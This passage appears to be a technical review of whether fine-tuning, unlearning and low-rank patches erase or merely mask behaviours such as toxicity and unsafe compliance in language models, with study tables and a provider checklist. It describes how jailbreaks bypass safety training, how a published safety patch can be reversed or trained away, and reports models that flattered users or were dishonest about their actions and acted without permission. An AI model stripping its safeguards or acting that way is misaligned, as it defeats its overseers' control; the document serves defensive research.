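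In some settings the skill really did seem to be lost. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the Tracr models at a learning rate of 0.1, retraining at a much lower rate did not bring back the counting of "a". At 0.01 it did. The data mattered too. If the numbers of "a"s and "b"s always differed by the same amount, the model continued to attend to "a" even after fine-tuning at 0.1. The skill was lost only when the updates were large and the model could not solve the new task by reusing the old skill. (The retraining deliberately used a lower rate than the fine-tuning, so a failed revival is weaker evidence of erasure than a successful one is of masking.)

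A more realistic test used language models with 91 million parameters, trained to write children's stories on request. The researchers fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, but probes could still detect twists almost as well as before. They then trained these models, and a control that had seen no twists in pretraining, on stories with twists. In the most useful comparison, both the fine-tuned model and the control started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the fine-tuned model had reached 75% and the control 81%.

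The advantage at 30 steps, 56% against 31%, is less certain than it looks. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from 16 stories, which would make the difference nine stories against five. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned models reached a low loss within 30 to 300 steps and the control never got that low.

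A wrapper as simple as "add one" would need very little rank, so an adapter could easily learn it. But these models learned wrappers during full fine-tuning, so allowing every weight to change does not prevent them.

### Toxic text and unsafe requests

Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, an older language model, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They located directions in the feed-forward weights that promote toxic words, then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The model wrote less toxic text afterward, but the toxic directions had barely changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's internal activity so that it no longer activated them. When the researchers made these directions easier to activate, the toxicity came back without retraining. This is a clear case of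 masking by full fine-tuning, since the training updated the model's own weights rather than an adapter.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied refusals in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, also with full updates. They found that safety training makes small changes to the feed-forward weights. These changes move unsafe requests toward the weights' null space, the set of inputs that a matrix maps to zero. Jailbreak prompts produce internal activity closer to that of safe requests, so the model processes them as safe.

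The deleting update in the two-by-two example mapped an input to zero. Here, though, safety training removes a layer's response to requests the model recognizes as unsafe. The knowledge needed to answer them can remain elsewhere in the weights, and a request in an unfamiliar form can still reach it.

### How far the model has moved

If a mask leaves most of the model unchanged, the amount of internal change might indicate whether forgetting will last. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They classified forgetting by whether relearning restores performance on the forget set and whether the model also loses what it should keep, in which case they call the forgetting "catastrophic".

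At each layer, they take the plane formed by the two main directions of the original model's activity and measure how far the average activity moves in it. Their summary measure is this distance averaged over all layers. They also measure centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall geometry of two sets of activations, and the Fisher information described earlier.

The table shows results for Yi-6B after 100 successive unlearning requests with gradient ascent. The forget set came from scientific abstracts and computer code, and the original model's accuracy on it was 78.9%. The learning rates are typical of full fine-tuning, so the unlearning probably updated all the model's weights.

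| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after unlearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

At the two lower rates, the model seemed to have lost almost everything and then recovered. At the highest rate it did not recover, but the unlearning had broken the model, since accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep also ended at 1.8%, down from 65.5%. NPO did less damage at the highest rate, and accuracy on the forget set recovered only partly, from 37.8% to 57.0%.

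These runs used the forget set for relearning and had no control model that had never learned the material, so some of the recovery could be new learning. Accuracy after relearning exceeded the original model's, reaching 83.8% with one method. The recovery on retained material is better evidence of masking. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, training on the forget set also raised accuracy on the retained material from 6.2% to 65.0%, and such brief training is very unlikely to have taught the model all of that from scratch.

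Xu and colleagues also looked for forgetting that was both irreversible and limited to the forget set. They came closest with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%, but accuracy on the retained material also fell by 9.6 points. In a second run, at a higher learning rate, accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8% and recovered to 31.5%.

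They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because the relearning used nothing from the forget set, only retained material in the first run and unrelated text in the second. In the main experiments, even a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The distance measure doesn't show whether the forgetting is irreversible either. It was 11.8 after the first WAGLE run, almost the same as the 11.5 in the gradient-ascent run that recovered completely. The very large distance at the highest learning rate did predict that the model would not recover, but a moderate distance seems compatible with either outcome.

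### Testing the measurements

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, tested how well such measurements detect knowledge, using 30 small Llama models that had learned a set of invented facts and 30 that had not. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups, CKA scored 0.648 and a measure based on Fisher information scored 0.712. Both scores came from comparing each model with one that had never learned the facts, whereas Xu and colleagues compared their models with the original model. The low scores are still a reason not to treat similarity as a measure of the knowledge in a model.

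Activation patching did best, at 0.971. It works as follows:

1. Run the original model, which knows the fact, on a question and its answer, and record the log-probability it gives the answer.
2. At one layer, replace its activity at the positions where it predicts the answer with activity from a never-learned control, and measure how far the log-probability falls.
3. Repeat the replacement with activity from the unlearned model.
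4. Divide the second fall by the first.

If the control's activity lowers the log-probability by 1.3 and the unlearned model's activity lowers it by 0.3, the ratio is 0.23. By this measure, unlearning has removed 23% of what the layer contributed. The final score averages these ratios over the layers that matter for the fact.

Patching can find knowledge that a simpler readout misses. The logit lens passes activity from a middle layer directly to the model's output stage to see which word it makes most likely. In one model trained to answer "I don't know", the overall erasure score for the answer "historical fiction" was 0.80 with the logit lens and 0.21 with patching. At the middle layers where the logit lens showed complete erasure, the original model's later layers could still recover most of the answer.

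In another model trained to say "I don't know", unlearning reached a depth of 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 for every other type, including names and book titles. Averaging over all questions would hide that difference.

Patching can also err in the opposite direction, because badly disrupted activity lowers the log-probability just as missing knowledge does. The score stops at 1, so it can't distinguish excessive damage from erasure. This may matter for RMU, given its random target. Its best setting scored 0.667, slightly above NPO's 0.619. Yet Chen and colleagues, using the same benchmark and a similar model, found that RMU's facts returned much faster than NPO's. The settings differed, so this isn't a direct contradiction. Still, it is a reason to continue running relearning tests, even though Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that a good patching score could let developers skip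 them. (Judging by the learning rates, their unlearning runs probably used full updates too.)

The similarity of activations also depends on how they are represented. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of logical reasoning. At a late layer, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.960, where 1 means an identical direction. The similarity was 0.557 when measured on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at once.

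Both numbers are correct. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length, so the first number is consistent with a substantial change. The autoencoder sets any feature below a cutoff to zero, so a small shift can switch features on or off and make the change look larger. One could use the same training run to argue that fine-tuning left the model almost intact or that it changed much of it.

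### Comparing low-rank and full updates

The wrapper and toxicity studies used full updates, so direct comparisons are needed to see whether low-rank updates behave differently. Most such comparisons measure how well a model learns a new task, which is only indirect evidence about whether it erases a learned behavior.

Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA disturbed the base model less than full fine-tuning did, but often learned less too. After continued training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, full fine-tuning solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems. LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4%, about what full fine-tuning had reached after 4 billion tokens. When trained on instruction examples instead of raw code, LoRA solved 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64 after four passes through the data. At rank 256 it solved 49.8%, matching the best result from full fine-tuning.

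Forgetting also tended to increase with rank, and LoRA did not always forget less than full fine-tuning. After continued training on mathematical text, rank-256 LoRA models and fully fine-tuned models kept about the same general ability (scores of 0.616 and 0.613). The fully fine-tuned models learned more math, solving 29.3% of the problems at their best, compared with 20.3% for the LoRA models.

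This suggests that low-rank training tends to preserve abilities it doesn't target, including unwanted ones. But "forgetting" here means lower scores on ordinary tests, so full fine-tuning may have only masked some of the abilities the models "forgot".

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA training produced singular vectors with large singular values that were unlike any in the original weight matrix. They call these intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning did not produce them. When they scaled these dimensions down after training, the model recovered much of its lost ability to predict text like its pretraining data and lost little performance on the new task. Much of LoRA's forgetting therefore came from the intruder dimensions, and the forgetting was partly reversible.

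That pattern looks more like overriding a behavior than deleting it. Deleting one of a matrix's existing singular directions would lower its singular value to zero and add no new direction. If a repaired model contains strong intruders, the repair may have left the old behavior in place and added something that overrides it. Intruders don't prove this, since an adapter can delete one response and create a new direction while learning something else. An engineer with the original weights could scale the intruders down and see whether the unwanted behavior returns.

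*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, provided that the adapters covered all the main matrices and the learning rate was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity or the batches were very large.

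A repair usually involves a few thousand examples, so it probably falls in the range where the two methods match. If a low-rank repair fails there, lack of capacity is not the most likely explanation. But the methods match only in the sense that they reach a similar loss, and the distillation experiments with Korean and arithmetic showed that models with similar loss can retain different traces in their weights.

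### Rank and random noise

If one infers the depth of a weight change from its rank, the answer depends on how one measures rank. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares several measures on full fine-tuning updates and on random matrices of the same shape.

Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. Counting every value at least 1% as large as the largest gives a rank of 101. Biderman and colleagues instead counted how many directions are needed to hold 90% of the energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values. The total here is 200, so reaching 180 takes the strongest direction and 80 of the others, for a rank of 81. Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy of the strongest direction, which gives 200/100 = 2.

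The next table gives the same three measures, as shares of the maximum possible rank, for Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning on instructions.

| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Directions holding 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The update consists of a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, which is why it is hard to distinguish from noise by the first measure but far more concentrated by the last.

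The shape of an update indicates little about what the model learned. Training on Wikipedia articles or code produced much the same pattern as training on instructions. DPO produced nearly the same stable rank whether its preference labels were correct or half of them were swapped at random. The most concentrated updates came from training on text with its words in scrambled order, so a concentrated update is not evidence of a precise repair.

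Measuring the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after training can be even less informative, because the rank can stay nearly the same while the model loses abilities. Altaf added random changes as large as a real fine-tuning update. These hardly affected a common measure of the matrix's effective rank but cut the model's accuracy on school math problems from 60% to 5%.

Storage precision can also distort the measurements. In Altaf's first runs, which stored the weights in a 16-bit format, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, because rounding eliminated the small updates. The later runs used 32 bits and avoided this.

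These results complicate the argument that only a high-rank update can undo full fine-tuning. Restoring the old weights exactly requires high rank because the fine-tuning change includes many weaker directions, but a low-rank correction aimed at the few strongest directions might remove most of the effect on behavior. In Perin and colleagues' experiment, six directions per matrix were enough to reproduce the refusals. The weaker directions can still matter for relearning, as they did after Fu and Gao's one-direction edit.

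## Patching a deployed model with a low-rank update

A company that finds an unwanted behavior in a deployed model needs to fix it quickly without disturbing the rest of the model's behavior. Low-rank adapters suit this because they take little compute to train, are easy to distribute, and tend to preserve other abilities. A patch that only masks the behavior may still be worth shipping, provided the company knows what could bring the behavior back.

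### Adapters trained only on refusals

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, make the strongest case for low-rank patches. They trained adapters, usually of rank 8, on 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), each paired with a safe response. They compared the adapters with full fine-tuning, both on the same data and on a mixture that added 12,000 general examples.

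The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. WildJailbreak is a set of jailbreaks that this training did not include, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems.

| Training | WildJailbreak success | MATH-500 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45% | 45.6% | 53.5% |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| Full, refusals and general data | 15.3% | 42.0% | 63.4% |

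The adapter blocked almost as many jailbreaks as full fine-tuning did and barely reduced math ability or general knowledge. Adding general data to full fine-tuning preserved most of the math ability but lost most of the safety gain on this test.

The MMLU score of 9.3% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the fully fine-tuned model probably gave no answer to many of the questions. Mou and colleagues found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. Full fine-tuning may therefore have masked much of the model's knowledge rather than erased it. These runs also seem to have been too aggressive, and a gentler full run might have produced results closer to the adapter's.

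The adapters did less well on other models. WildJailbreak success fell from 40.05% to 7.8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 56.7% to 7.15% on Mistral-7B. Mistral's MMLU score also dropped by about three points. The training method also mattered. When Mou and colleagues trained the Llama adapter with DPO instead of ordinary supervised training, 11.15% of the jailbreaks still worked.

Companies tend to discover jailbreaks a few at a time. To imitate this, Mou and colleagues divided the 15 types of jailbreak in their data into three groups and added one group per round. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama fell to 10.8%, then 5.75%, then 1.5%, while the model's MATH-500 score ended where it had started. Training on all 15 types at once worked better than training in rounds, especially for Qwen, where the attacks still succeeded 14.55% of the time after the third round.

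The three-round experiment also included full fine-tuning, which blocked fewer jailbreaks than the adapters and lowered Llama's MMLU score by about ten points. But full fine-tuning used DPO while the adapters used supervised training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed the set of attacks in advance, whereas real attackers would write new jailbreaks for each patched version.

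### What a nearly orthogonal update leaves in place

Mou and colleagues explain the mild side effects by the direction of the updates. They took the eight input directions to which the original matrix responds most strongly, as the columns of V₀, and the eight strongest input directions of the update, as the columns of V_Δ. Their measure of similarity is the largest entry of

V_ΔᵀV₀,

which is near 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if they share a direction. Adapters usually scored below 0.1 and full fine-tuning above 0.4. The adapters' updates were larger than the full ones in most layers, so small size does not explain why they did less damage.

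A score below 0.1 is not very surprising, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, and two random sets of eight directions would typically score about 0.04. Full fine-tuning's overlap with the main directions may be more informative, because chance would not produce a score of 0.4.

The property that makes the patch safe for other abilities also limits what it can remove. Suppose v is one of the main input directions of the original matrix W₀, and the update is exactly perpendicular to it, so that ΔWv = 0. Then

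(W₀ + ΔW)v = W₀v,

and the patched matrix responds to v just as it did before. If a math skill depends on v, the skill is protected. If part of the unwanted behavior depends on v, that part is protected too.

The adapters may still have erased something, because the measure covers only eight directions out of thousands and an update could delete responses along weaker ones. But the training data taught the models when to refuse and didn't require them to lose the knowledge behind a harmful answer. Mou and colleagues also found that, compared with full fine-tuning, the adapters changed internal activity more on jailbreaks and less on harmless requests. That is consistent with a patch that detects dangerous requests and makes the model refuse them. The researchers did not retrain the patched models to see whether the harmful answers returned.

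### A rank-one patch taken from the original model

Many people fine-tune public models and publish the results, sometimes with weaker refusals than the original had. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tried to restore those refusals without any training. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original aligned model, subtracted the average internal activity on the harmless prompts from the average on the harmful ones, and scaled the difference to length one. The result, v, is the "safety direction". In their main version, each layer has its own v, and the patch adds

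ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

to matrices that write to the layer's output. This increases the part of the matrix's output that points along v by a fraction λ. If the output is (3, 1), v is (0, 1) and λ is 0.2, the new output is (3, 1.2). With λ = −1 it would be (3, 0), which deletes the safety direction. Han and Takahashi warn that an attacker could reverse a published patch in this way to weaken refusals.

On eight models derived from Llama-3.2-1B, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. The original aligned model scored 55.8. RESTA, an older method that adds a correction with no rank limit, raised the score by 5.9 points. The two methods tied on an overall average that also covered cybersecurity, general ability and willingness to answer harmless requests, so the rank limit did not obviously hurt the patch's performance.

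Three of the eight models had a lower overall average after the patch. The four models derived from Llama-3.1-8B gained only 1.3 points in safety, but fine-tuning had not lowered their average safety. The four derived from Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.6 points in safety but lost 7.6 in willingness to answer harmless requests. Small differences are weak evidence, because the three AI judges that scored the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of them.

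The patch could restore refusals even if fine-tuning had erased them, so their return doesn't show that they were only masked. The patch's direction comes from the original model, and the W in the formula appears to come from there too, because Han and Takahashi store one update and add it to every derived model. Suppose that, for some harmful request, the original matrix's output along v is 1 and fine-tuning has reduced it to 0. With λ = 1, the patch adds 1 and restores the full signal, although the fine-tuned matrix had kept none of it.

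The patch needs later layers that still turn the signal into a refusal, so its success suggests that those layers survived. One of the eight models, Llama-3.2-1B before instruction training, is a useful control. It never had the aligned model's refusal training, so any improvement in it cannot come from uncovering refusals that fine-tuning had hidden. The results would be evidence of surviving refusals only if the other models improved more than this one.

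### A patch that changes no weights

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) did not change the model's weights. Their patch is a learned prefix of 50 artificial tokens placed before every prompt. They first trained it to imitate a safer model's answers, then used DPO to raise the probability of those answers relative to the original model's. The next table compares the prefix with LoRA on Llama-2-7B, using prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

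| Patch | Trained parameters | Toxicity after patching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 0.21 | 73.08% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 0.24 | 69.23% |
| Learned prefix | 0.2 million | 0.24 | 69.23% |

The prefix cannot have erased anything from the weights, but it reduced toxicity exactly as much as the rank-one adapter and nearly as much as the rank-16 one. A drop of this size is therefore not evidence that an adapter has removed the behavior. Masking can also hold up fairly well against adversarial prompts. When Arif and colleagues attacked the patched models with jailbreaks that adapt to the target, the models resisted about as well as the safer models they imitated.

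Patches for different problems did not combine well. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and another against gender bias. The toxicity prefix alone lowered the share of prompts that produced toxic text from 100% to 43%, but averaging the two prefixes returned it to 100%. When they trained one prefix on both problems in turn, with some of the toxicity data mixed into the second stage, the share was 58%. Mou and colleagues had more success with repeated patches, but all of their patches taught the model to refuse.

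### Who can undo a patch

If the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, ordinary users can change only their prompts. The main risk is then that some prompts will bring the patched behavior back, as with the repaired GPT-4o that still gave some misaligned answers in a code format. Users can come across such a prompt without knowing that a patch exists, and attackers can search for one automatically.

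A provider that sells fine-tuning gives customers a second way to undo the patch, even if they never see the weights. The provider can limit the damage by controlling the training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of SaLoRA, a form of LoRA that constrains updates to protect safety behavior. After harmless fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. But when 5% of the training examples were harmful, attacks on SaLoRA succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen, not much below the 94% to 96% for ordinary LoRA. *CSULoRA* (2026) proposes reducing the parts of a customer's trained adapter that conflict with an estimated safety subspace.

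With public weights, the provider has no such control. Anyone can leave off a patch that comes as a separate adapter, and people who downloaded the model before the patch may never install it. Merging the patch into a new release prevents users from omitting it by accident, but someone with the previous release can subtract the difference between the two, and anyone can train the patch away. Even a well-meaning user can lose the refusals by adding an adapter for another purpose. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes this as a supply-chain problem, where a third party's specialist adapter removes refusal behavior from the combined model.

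The provider's own next round of training can also undo a patch. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that generates images from text. The researchers used two existing methods, ESD and SDD, to stop the model from producing nudity, then fine-tuned it on harmless cartoon and anime-style pictures. The table gives the share of images with exposed body parts, which was 56.5% for the unmodified model. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three sets of pictures.

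| Safety method | Type of update | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Full | 11.5% | 27.4% |
| ESD | LoRA | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| ESD | LoRA, detached during training | 4.5% | 6.1% |
| SDD | Full | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| SDD | LoRA | 3.7% | 29.1% |
| SDD | LoRA, detached during training | 3.7% | 1.8% |

In one test, neither low-rank nor full safety training was consistently more durable, but a separate test of ESD favored full updates. After later low-rank training on Pokémon pictures, the share of unsafe images rose from 3.90% to 20.02% when the safety fix was an adapter, but stayed near 9% when it was a full update. The two tests don't support a general rule about how rank affects durability.

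Kim and colleagues noticed that when the safety adapter stayed in place during training, the new adapter partly learned its opposite. Subtracting that new adapter from the original model reduced nudity even when the prompt asked for it. To prevent this, they detached the safety adapter, trained a new adapter on the original weights so that it had nothing to counteract, and then attached both.

This gives providers a reason to keep a separate copy of the patch, even if they release a merged version. They could remove the patch before the next round of training and add it back afterward. They would still need to test the result, because the new training may change the internal directions the patch relies on. The method also doesn't protect against someone who wants to restore the unsafe behavior.

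### How providers have fixed deployed models

OpenAI has published the most detailed accounts of such fixes. They describe changed prompts, a rollback and further training, but do not mention low-rank updates.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt. A comparison of the prompts, linked by Willison (2025), shows that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone. The day after the prompt change, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

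The prompt change could only mask the habit, since it left the weights unchanged. The rollback removed everything the model had learned from the update, good and bad, because it restored a version that had never received the update. Any sycophancy already in that version would remain. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to refine its "core training techniques", but did not disclose whether that meant low-rank or full updates.

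A clearer example of a mask involves a harmless habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, OpenAI unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, perhaps because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training data.

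OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered the creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. In Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction telling the model not to mention the creatures. OpenAI knew that the habit was still in the model, and it published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

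More serious problems have led OpenAI to restrict or withhold models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model, trained it further, added monitoring and replayed past failures before restoring limited access. It does not specify what kind of weight update the company used. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so there was no deployed model to patch (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about its actions and sometimes acted without permission.

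That same month OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six initial reports. Such reports would be more useful for judging repairs if they stated which weights a fix changed, the rank of the change, and how the company tested it afterward.

### Checks before calling a behavior removed

A provider usually has an advantage over outside researchers, because it may have saved the model from before the bad training. That version can serve as the never-learned control. Before calling a behavior removed, the provider should do the following:

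1. Test enough answers. If none of 240 answers shows the behavior, the true rate could still be about 1.25% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the number of answers). With 3,000 answers the limit is 0.1%, which would still allow a thousand bad answers in every million.
2. Use prompts that are likely to bring the behavior back. These should include the format and subject of the bad training data, replays of the failures that users reported, and attacks designed for the patched model. Testing should continue after release, because, as OpenAI notes on its alignment blog, some failures appear only in real use.
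3. Test the model as people will run it, which means at the precision they will use, with different system prompts and with any other adapters they are likely to attach. If the patch depends on a prompt or a detachable adapter, test what happens without it.
4. Measure the side effects, including refusals of harmless requests. A model that has stopped working properly can pass every test for bad behavior. The GPT-4o update shows the reverse problem, in which good general scores hid a specific fault that no release test tracked.
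5. Train the patched model on harmless data, using both low-rank and full updates, and test it again. The data should include whatever the provider plans to use for the next update.
6. Run a relearning test on the patched model and the control, with matched settings, several learning rates and frequent measurements.

A patch that passes every test except the relearning test may be good enough for a model that stays on the provider's servers, but the provider should claim only that the patch suppresses the behavior. If the patched model relearns the behavior no faster than the control at any of the settings, and still works normally, the provider has good evidence of removal. If no control exists, as with most knowledge from the original training, even a patch that withstands retraining doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or only masked. A provider that must remove such knowledge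 can distill the model into a new network or retrain on filtered data, which are stronger options but take far more compute than training an adapter.
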